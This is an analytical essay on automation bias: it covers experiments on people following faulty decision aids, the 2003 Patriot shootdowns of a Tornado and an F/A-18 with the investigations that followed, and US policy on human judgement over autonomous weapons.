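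The 3 per cent figure makes unaided people look more capable than they were. On the six critical events, the experimenters counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing. On ordinary events a response had to be correct, and by that standard the unaided group failed almost one time in five. The comparison between the two groups on those six events is still fair, and the gap is very large.

Trust in the aid does not fully explain these errors. Participants followed the aid even though they thought, on average, that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. The report's table of correlations shows that those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors, although the report's text describes the opposite pattern. Errors of commission correlated more strongly (0.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the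 task. The participants answered these questions afterwards, so their mistakes may have influenced their answers.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In simulated flights, the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today, yet they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone did not justify a shutdown. In another team's experiment, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with paper checklists.

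### When following the aid makes sense

The students with the aid still did better overall. They gave about 11.2 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 ordinary events, and about 6.2 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. Using the aid is therefore the sensible choice if all mistakes are equally serious.

The balance changes once some mistakes cost more than others:

11.2 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 1.8

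If a mistake caused by the aid's failure does more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without the aid. In air defence the ratio could be above or below 1.8, depending on whether a wrong label or a slow response would kill more people.

If all errors were equally serious and the students behaved the same way, they would have gained from any aid that failed on fewer than about one event in five. This is only a rough guide, because real users would probably change their behaviour as the failure rate rose.

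Relying on an aid in general does not justify ignoring a gauge that contradicts it. The gauges were on the same screen, and the students knew they were accurate and could have treated each prompt as a cue to check them. But looking took attention away from the joystick task, and the aid had not made that task easier. Both groups tracked the target about equally well and found the work equally hard.

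An aid's record of good advice is also mostly evidence of how it handles ordinary cases. An aid that has been right a thousand times may have faced the same few situations repeatedly, and its next failure is likely to come in a new one. The difference between familiar and new situations mattered in 2003 for Patriot crews, whom the Army had trained to trust the system.

Some people rely on automation too little. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made the whole system perform worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

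### Does a second person help?

Skitka tested this with 144 students on the same flight task, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

On average, crews missed 1.9 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.3 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. If one person misses about three events in ten and two people fail independently, a pair should miss only about one in ten, but the pairs missed far more. A second check adds little when the same thing misleads both, as with the two warning screens fed by one faulty computer. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task.

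The experiment tested three other remedies. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no clear effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but it did not help students notice events that the aid failed to announce, when there was no instruction on the screen to prompt doubt.

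Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether accountability changed how pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits monitored automation. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, including on how often they checked the automation. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so careful people may simply be more likely both to check and to feel accountable.

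The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there. This makes it harder to learn from interviews after an accident, as with the Vincennes crew's memories of a descending aircraft.

To disagree with the aid in these experiments, participants only had to take a glance and perhaps accept a slightly worse score on the joystick task. They didn't have to contradict a superior. Even so, the students followed most of the wrong instructions. One possible explanation, which Aviation Today attributes to Skitka and her colleagues, is that people treat a computer as an authority, partly because they think it is smarter than they are. In a command post, refusal can also mean disobeying an order or taking the blame for a missed attack, and none of these experiments measured how much those consequences discourage people from disagreeing.

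### Tactical displays after the Vincennes

The U.S. Navy responded to the shootdown with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the mistakes that experienced officers made in simulated missions with the displays then in use. The officers confused similar track numbers, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first judgement of a threat despite new information.

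Two of these mistakes closely resemble explanations that people have offered for the reported dive on 3 July 1988. The simulations show that trained officers can make both mistakes even when they are not under fire, but they cannot show which, if either, occurred on the Vincennes.

The researchers built a display to support the officers' judgement while leaving them as many decisions as possible. One version plotted each track's past altitude and range, used an arrow to show whether it was climbing or descending, and listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment. It also listed what an officer would have to assume to accept that assessment, for example that an aircraft was carrying a weapon.

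Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the display in a simulator. Each team handled two scenarios with the display beside its usual equipment and two with that equipment alone. In the scenarios, many ambiguous aircraft and ships appeared in a short time. With the display, teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

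Eight teams is a small sample, though comparing each team with itself makes the result more convincing. The test could not separate the effects of the display's parts, and defending a ship more actively is different from recognising an airliner, so the result does not show that the altitude arrow would have saved Flight 655. But the participants were trained officers doing something close to their real job, and better information improved their performance without a computer telling them what to do.

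### Choosing a missile with ranked advice

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied what happens when the computer does recommend an answer. The Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight, and a single strike might involve 128 missiles. A computer could easily list the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, but it was less clear whether the computer should also rank them.

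The experimenters trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half and tested them on a paper table of missiles and targets. Each student solved one problem with the computer's ranking and one without. For half the students, the ranking was wrong because it did not account for a piece of intelligence they had received.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, and whether its advice was right made no difference to their speed. The ranking did not significantly change their overall accuracy, but students given wrong advice made more errors than those given correct advice. This looks like automation bias, but the wrong-advice problem also required students to consider an extra fact, which alone may have made it harder. Cummings and Guerlain say their test does not establish cause and effect.

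They left the ranking out of the next prototype. The computer would find the possible missiles automatically, and the operator would choose among them without a recommendation. They also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice, in which those with a decision aid did better than those without one when the advice was accurate and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that displays show only the situation, and not give advice, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

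The flight simulation results suggest that requiring perfect reliability is too strict as a general rule. The Tomahawk decision was better justified, because the algorithm might never receive important facts, such as a warning that another target would soon appear, and sending an expensive missile to the wrong place could have severe consequences.

### Who takes advice from AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify military aircraft in pictures. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures with some features hidden, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested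 and trained or as still being tested and trained, and chose at random whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and there were only two options, so it would have contradicted their first answer about half the time. They therefore probably gave way in a little under half of the disagreements.

Among people advised by the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that novices avoid AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot use better judgement.

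However, switching is an imperfect measure of bias because it includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right on average, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable to take advice from a supposedly well-tested system. The best evidence for the theory is that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that improved the answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

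People followed the well-tested human analyst most, ahead of the well-tested AI. When the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI. People therefore defer to confident humans as well as to machines, as the Vincennes crew's acceptance of a shouted report also suggests.

The survey is weaker evidence about people who check the work of current AI models. Its participants received a one-word answer about a picture and did not have to find a mistake in a long, plausible argument or a large piece of software. Checking those can take far more effort, and a wrong answer may be much harder to recognise.

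### From student volunteers to combat crews

Most of these participants were students or members of the public with an hour or two of training at most, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Professional crews know their equipment far better and have stronger reasons to care. But the pilots in the false fire test were also professionals, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users.

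Combat could also make people worse at monitoring automation. The aid in the flight simulation failed on 12 of 100 events, often enough for students to learn that it could be wrong. A crew might go months without seeing its system make a serious mistake, then encounter one while tired, frightened and under orders. The experiments do not show whether better training would outweigh these pressures, so their percentages should not be applied to a Patriot battery.

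Laboratory tasks also have a known right answer. Skitka's students could check a gauge that never failed, while an air defence crew may have only a silent transponder and an ambiguous course to go on. A crew that follows the computer might be biased, or might be making the best use of poor evidence. Investigators who know how the engagement ended will find it hard to tell which.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause. They argue that several mechanisms can lead to the same missed error, so retraining the operators will not always help. Someone who never looked at the gauge needs a different remedy from someone who looked, doubted the computer and was afraid to object.

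These experiments also mainly measure how people respond to failures that the experimenters planted. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that designers too often treat variation in human behaviour as a defect, even though their own training, procedures and automation depend on it. Petrov's judgement in 1983 was variation of this kind, and a test that scores people on whether they follow the correct gauge cannot record it.

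## Patriot: from automatic mode to the shootdowns of 2003

In the flight simulations, the experimenters warned students that the automated aid could make mistakes. The U.S. Army, by contrast, trained its Patriot crews to trust the system before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Within two weeks of the start of the war, the crews had shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between those losses, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet.

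### An automatic mode built for nuclear war

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic engagement rules from Safeguard. A Safeguard crew gave permission to start, and the computer then fought most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to fight "the first salvo of the Battle of Armageddon at the edge of space". Few friendly objects would be up there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would matter far less than a missed warhead.

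Patriot works much lower, where friendly fighters, enemy bombers and airliners can all be in the same airspace. Mistakes in identifying a track are more likely there, and they kill people on one's own side. Hawley's early studies and the first official guidance therefore opposed automatic fire at aircraft. According to Hawley, the developers included the automatic mode because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

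*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, puts much of the blame on the way the Army bought Patriot. It describes a "waterfall" process in which officials fix the requirements, then engineers design, build and test in sequence. Soldiers try the product near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. Hawley recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the panel, so crews had to use it.

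### How the 1991 war made automatic fire normal

Upgrades from 1988 onward gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, which are crude missiles of this type, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because they could not work through an engagement fast enough themselves.

The Army first reported that Patriots had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds they targeted. It later cut the claim to 24 destroyed warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied video of 28 engagements and found no destroyed warhead in any. Congress's auditors found strong evidence for only about nine per cent of the reported intercepts, according to Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

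The deadliest Patriot error of that war was a failure to engage a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The software's timekeeping had become less precise the longer the computer ran, so the computer could not track the missile and the crew could not use their authority to approve a shot. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

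Friendly aircraft also reportedly had narrow escapes in 1991, but no Patriot shot one down. Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself" and began to rely on the automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known problems of supervising automation and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training to be more careful. Twelve years later a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team read the paper and told Hawley he had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

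Instead, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley's (2007) review for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts at the battery and battalion consoles. Crews practised fighting an air battle much as they practised setting up the equipment, by mastering a routine. Hawley quotes a phrase that describes the official culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

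The Army had evidence that the trust was misplaced. Boese reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint exercise in March 2000 and had simulated engagements of friendly forces in another in April 2002. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Officials often dismissed the human side of such failures as training issues to fix later, and Hawley found that they never fixed most of them. According to *Machine Failing*, testers had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. Developers did not correct the fault, and trainers did not tell the crews about it.

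### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, though a battery could also fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, which would be aimed at the battery's radar. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. As the second one, ZG710, began to descend, a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no answer. The crew fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

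For its report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), an RAF Board of Inquiry examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from both countries' personnel. Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including a lack of response to IFF. The criteria covered many missiles in use around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Board thought the software should have used much narrower criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis, McCarthy (2013) explains that the criteria were probably this broad because the Army sends Patriot all over the world, and the same software has to recognise whatever a crew might meet.

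The Tornado's apparent IFF failure is harder to explain. Ground crew had tested the encrypted IFF, Mode 4, before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any challenge during the flight. It thought a power failure was the most likely cause and learned that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. The two airmen could follow the procedure for returning with a broken IFF only if they knew theirs was broken.

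The battery had few other ways to identify the aircraft. All coalition aircraft used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into this battery's equipment. The battery's main communications set was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought this might explain the missing codes. The limited communications also left the crew without a wider picture of the air traffic around them, which the Board thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

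The lack of a reply helped the computer classify the Tornado as a missile, and then seemed to confirm that classification when the battery challenged the track. Mode 1 might not have helped much, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would also have stopped Mode 1 replies. A working link to the battalion would have been a better safeguard, since another unit might have known where the Tornado was without a reply.

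The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Board, and if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but the Board's deserves more weight because the Board had the witness statements. A minute is enough for a short radio call to the next battery, but little time for a crew that has learned to fire early and has never practised recognising false alarms.

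In the Board's account, people considered this engagement and chose to fire. They had the formal authority to refuse and possibly enough time, but they had no information that contradicted the computer and had not been trained to look for any.

### An American missile hits a Patriot radar

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The day before, the crew in Kuwait had fired because they mistakenly feared a missile of this type.

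Allied pilots already feared Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on aircrews who, when a battery locked on to them, dropped chaff to confuse its radar, manoeuvred violently and called the airborne controllers to get it to break the lock. The Defense Science Board says that the F-16 pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. Another pilot, quoted in *Machine Failing*, did not regret the loss and remarked that there was now one fewer Patriot radar to target them.

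U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, called these first two incidents "separate and distinct", according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. Their immediate causes were different, as one crew trusted a false label and one pilot shot at a radar. But in both cases, someone had only seconds or minutes to identify a friend and no dependable way to do it.

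### The order to bring the launchers to ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a "second look" before the system could fire. Semi-automatic mode would have provided one, but it was too slow for ballistic missiles, so they left the batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby. The computer could still track and assign targets, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

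On 2 April, Patriot batteries were protecting American troops near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad, against an expected chemical attack. Two Navy F/A-18s were flying south after bombing targets in Baghdad. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies military operations, an American E-3 surveillance radar aircraft was tracking the two jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the E-3's.

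A battery then reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command centre, which also took the track for a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, reported it too and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

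The battalion's tactical director, who was in charge of the engagement, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and only the launchers' standby status was keeping them from firing. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Two interceptors launched within seconds and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of the leading jet.

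In automatic mode this was an order to fire, whereas in semi-automatic mode somebody would still have had one more decision to make. Standby stopped the missiles, but it was a poor substitute for the approval step it replaced because the command that released them sounded like an order to prepare.

News accounts of the order differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary, which says that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that this step broke proper procedures. That wording fits Hawley's version better than it fits an explicit order to fire.

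Sources also disagree about the origin of the false missile. CNA and Central Command say that the system or its operators mistook White's F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a separate false track. In his account, the interceptor turned on its own radar seeker near the end of its flight to look for the missile, and found the F/A-18 instead.

Postol proposed a mechanism that would partly reconcile the two versions. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars stand close together and follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce "ghost tracks" that look like ballistic missiles. White's jet would then have been the source of the false track, though the operators thought they were shooting at something else. The second battery's report would also have been much weaker evidence than it seemed, because an interaction between the radars would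 have caused both reports. Postol called this an informed guess, and the Defense Science Board says there is often too little data to establish exactly what failed in these incidents.

Whichever version is right, the second look that commanders wanted did not happen. CNA found that the operator gave the order without examining the track data and had not been following the information that marked the jets as friendly. Nobody had taught the crews what to check during the pause that standby created.

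### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. That is a failure rate of 18 per cent, which sounds like a system that could hardly tell an aircraft from a missile. It was in fact right about friendly aircraft nearly all the time. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles. Suppose that one flight in 20,000 leads to a misclassification and a shot:

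41,000 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 2 friendly aircraft

2 ÷ (2 + 9) ≈ 18 per cent of engagements

At this rate the system and its crews handle 99.995 per cent of flights correctly. But with more than 4,500 friendly flights for each enemy missile, nearly one engagement in five is still aimed at a friendly aircraft. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms in missile warning, where a single alarm is weak evidence because the threat is rare.

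The share also depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If the number of friendly flights and the error rate stay the same, it changes like this:

| Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged | Friendly share of engagements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |

Patriot's designers planned for the conditions in the bottom row, but the crews in Iraq faced those in the top row. The Defense Science Board likewise judged the largely automatic procedure suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. With only nine missiles, the system would have needed to make no more than one such error in about 450,000 flights to bring the share down to 1 per cent.

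The figure of one in 20,000 comes from the losses that occurred, since nobody had measured the rate beforehand. Two losses are too few to estimate it precisely. A standard statistical interval for two rare, independent events runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 6,000, which would put the expected friendly share between 3 and 45 per cent. Flights are also a rough measure of exposure, because some never came near a battery and others passed several. The Board thought that the sixty or so Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

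The 18 per cent figure is also an average across two labels with different results. Ten of the eleven engagements were against tracks labelled as ballistic missiles, and nine of those labels were right. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile killed two British airmen. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and the Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the paper that Patriot needed much more restrictive rules of engagement if it could not distinguish a missile from an aircraft.

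Coyle's argument is strong for anti-radiation missiles. A commander who knew that the Iraqi air force was on the ground could have tightened the self-defence rule before the Tornado took off, at little risk to the batteries. The argument is weaker for ballistic missiles, since Iraq was firing those, and a crew that hesitated over every track might have let one through.

### What the automation achieved

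Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it protected. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the attacking missiles caused deaths or damage. A Central Command spokesperson told Boese that crews did not fire at six other missiles because of where the computer predicted they would land.

After the claims of 1991, some critics refused to believe this. Postol told the Los Angeles Times that he would accept the figures only if he saw the data, and that the Iraqi missiles were much easier to hit than Scuds. The Board's finding is better supported than the Army's early claims about the Gulf War, because the Board counted an engagement as a success only when enough other sensors had observed it, but its full report is secret. The Board agreed that the missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in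 flight as Scuds had, but said that they were still difficult targets because of their short range and the need to intercept possible chemical warheads at high altitude.

One Scud killed 28 people at Dhahran. If automatic fire prevented even one hit like that, it saved far more people than the three it killed. That is a good reason to have an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, as Hawley accepts, but it does not justify everything the Army did with the mode. A narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile would probably have saved the Tornado without affecting any of the nine intercepts. The F/A-18 is a harder case, because any check long enough to expose the false track could also have delayed a shot at a real missile.

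People who chose their own targets also killed friendly forces in that war. CNA attributes 19 of 109 American casualties in the 2003 fighting, or 17 per cent, to friendly fire. On 23 March an A-10 attack aircraft hit a Marine company near Nasiriyah at least eight times, after a ground unit had told the pilot that no friendly troops were north of a bridge. No computer had labelled the Marines hostile, and at least ten of them died. CNA concludes that a human decision to fire guarantees little by itself, and that planners can often prevent more mistakes by acting earlier. Near Karbala they could have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft or required the E-3 and the batteries to share one picture of the sky.

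### Where the investigators put the blame

Central Command gave the narrowest explanation of the Tornado's loss. It said a failed transponder had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF Board accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among eight contributory factors. The others included the software criteria, the crew's training, the missing communications and the route that planners had given the Tornado without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

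The Board did not rank its factors, so it is hard to tell which mattered most, but its recommendations give a better indication. They included more research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry added an IFF check of every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for all types of failure. Either addition could have saved the two airmen without any change to Patriot or its crew.

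The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents and found three main weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it. The different air defence systems could not reliably exchange and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The links needed to share tracks in the field were "simply not there", half a century after Robert Everett, a member of the task force, had worked on the same problem for SAGE. The third weakness was that Patriot's procedures, displays and software left the operators too little control.

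Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was troubled by what he called their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team concluded that the operators had done what the Army taught them. The developers had automated whatever they could and left the crews to catch the remaining errors, without testing whether people could do so. The Army then left the system's known faults out of the training, in effect hiding them from the crews.

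Hawley's claim that a poorly trained crew leaves the system fully automated in practice is stronger than the one in his 2011 Armed Forces Journal article. *Not by widgets alone* says only that poor training and extensive automation "can result in" such a system, and this cautious version fits the evidence better. The Tornado crew had a decision to make, but they could judge the label only by the rules and the lack of an IFF response that had helped produce it, so their approval added almost nothing. The stronger claim fits the F/A-18 case less well. A fully automatic system with its launchers ready would have fired on its own, but here the missiles stayed in their launchers until a person gave an order. White would probably have survived if the tactical director had waited. The director therefore had real power over the outcome, but gave the order without understanding what it would do.

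*Machine Failing* argues that better crews would probably not have made much difference, because poor IFF left even experienced operators with too little time and information to overrule the computer. This may be right about the Tornado, although the RAF Board found that a short delay would probably have changed the label, which suggests that a more patient crew might have avoided shooting it down. The argument is less convincing for the F/A-18, because remembering which mode the batteries were in takes no extra sensor or time and can be taught through practice.

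The article's discussion of why so many known faults survived until 2003 is more convincing, but late feedback from soldiers is only part of the answer. Tests and exercises had revealed the misclassifications in time to warn the crews. A warning could have been added to the training course for very little money, even if redesigning the software would have been slow and expensive.

The two American reviews are also in tension. The Defense Science Board and Hawley's team both wanted operators to have more control, but Hawley also considers reliable human supervision of a complex automated system an "unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. If he is right, another approval step helps only when the person approving has the skill and information to refuse, which the standby order near Karbala did not provide. The Army later changed both the controls and the training.

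### The proposed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It said the director could have stopped the engagement after the launch, because by then there was enough evidence that something was wrong. Hawley called this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as easier to foresee than it was. The board knew that the track was false and that a Navy pilot had died, so the signs of an error stood out. During the engagement, two batteries were reporting an incoming missile to the director, and it might have carried chemical weapons.

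The board had grounds for its conclusion. The E-3 was reporting the jets as friendly, CNA confirms that the operator had not looked at the available data, and Central Command found a breach of procedure. It is also reasonable to expect an officer in that position to know what an order will do.

The specific charge was much weaker, because it concerned what the director did after the launch. White radioed that he had seen two missiles rise, and his father told reporters that they reached the jet in less than ten seconds. In that time the director would have had to notice that the batteries had fired, realise that the order had caused it, find the evidence against a track that three groups of operators had accepted, and stop both interceptors. The avoidable mistake came earlier, when the director gave the order without checking the track or the mode. The Army shared the blame, since its training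 had discouraged such checks.

Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, Dennis, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the operators responsible.

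## Reforms and rules on human control after 2003

Patriot units belong to the Army but work under the Air Force's operational control. According to Hawley, after a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 in April 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically approved the shot. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

Authority moved to officers with a wider view of the airspace, much as the Secretary of Defense had intended in 1956 when he decided that SAGE would control the Army's gunners. The Tornado would have had a better chance under this rule, because the crew that fired on it knew little about other air traffic and would have had to ask an officer who knew more. The rule would have done less to prevent the loss of the F/A-18, because the tactical director did not realize they were ordering a launch and so would not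 have asked permission.

Asking the Air Force for permission slowed crews down, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for such a request. Hawley thinks the rule in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Patriot crews launched nothing more in that war, but they also had no more ballistic missiles to stop, so nobody found out whether permission would have come in time.

### Crews after the reforms

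The Army added a layer of oversight to the steps that lead to a launch. It also put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and instructors began to show trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its label for a track. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that the system could be wrong.

Much else had stayed the same by 2017. Training was not much longer, and most of the new material was added to old courses. The Army's routine personnel practices still moved soldiers off the consoles before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened during operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when operators faced unexpected situations they had not trained for.

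Those test incidents are the most worrying evidence because they concern crews' actions rather than the length of their training. However, Hawley gives no numbers, so the incidents may have become rarer. He had also spent years arguing for longer training, and the Army may have improved its courses since he wrote.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Patriot had operated for roughly two decades under the older requirement of "positive human control". Hawley saw little effect from this requirement on how developers built air defence systems or how crews used them. Nobody had defined the term, so no system or crew could clearly fail to meet the requirement.

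In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Department of Defense's 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, keeps that idea. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and autonomous in automatic mode, even when an operator is watching and can stop it.

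The directive's central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define this phrase. The rule does not require a person to approve each attack, and a commander's decision to switch on an automatic defence could satisfy it.

Other parts are more specific than "positive human control" was. The armed services must certify that operators have trained to exercise this judgement, and must test weapons in realistic conditions. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or request more input from them. Displays must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. A Patriot console that met this last requirement might have shown the tactical director in 2003 that readying a launcher would fire it.

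Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Each approval requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against very fast or very large attacks, if they target equipment and not people. Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles closely fits that description. The exemption is reasonable given how little time such attacks leave to respond, and exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing and training. However, it depends on what the weapon is meant to hit, and both shootdowns in 2003 began with a track wrongly labeled as a missile.

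Officials called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing technology programme. Experts told Breaking Defense much the same. The revision added a flowchart and a working group that made the review easier to complete, but no major new limits on weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon will not discuss how the review applies to any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict it is. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since added a provision on notification of those waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

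### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The order allowed 90 days for the rewrite and requires a review every year, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. That put the deadline in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, though it may have finished one.

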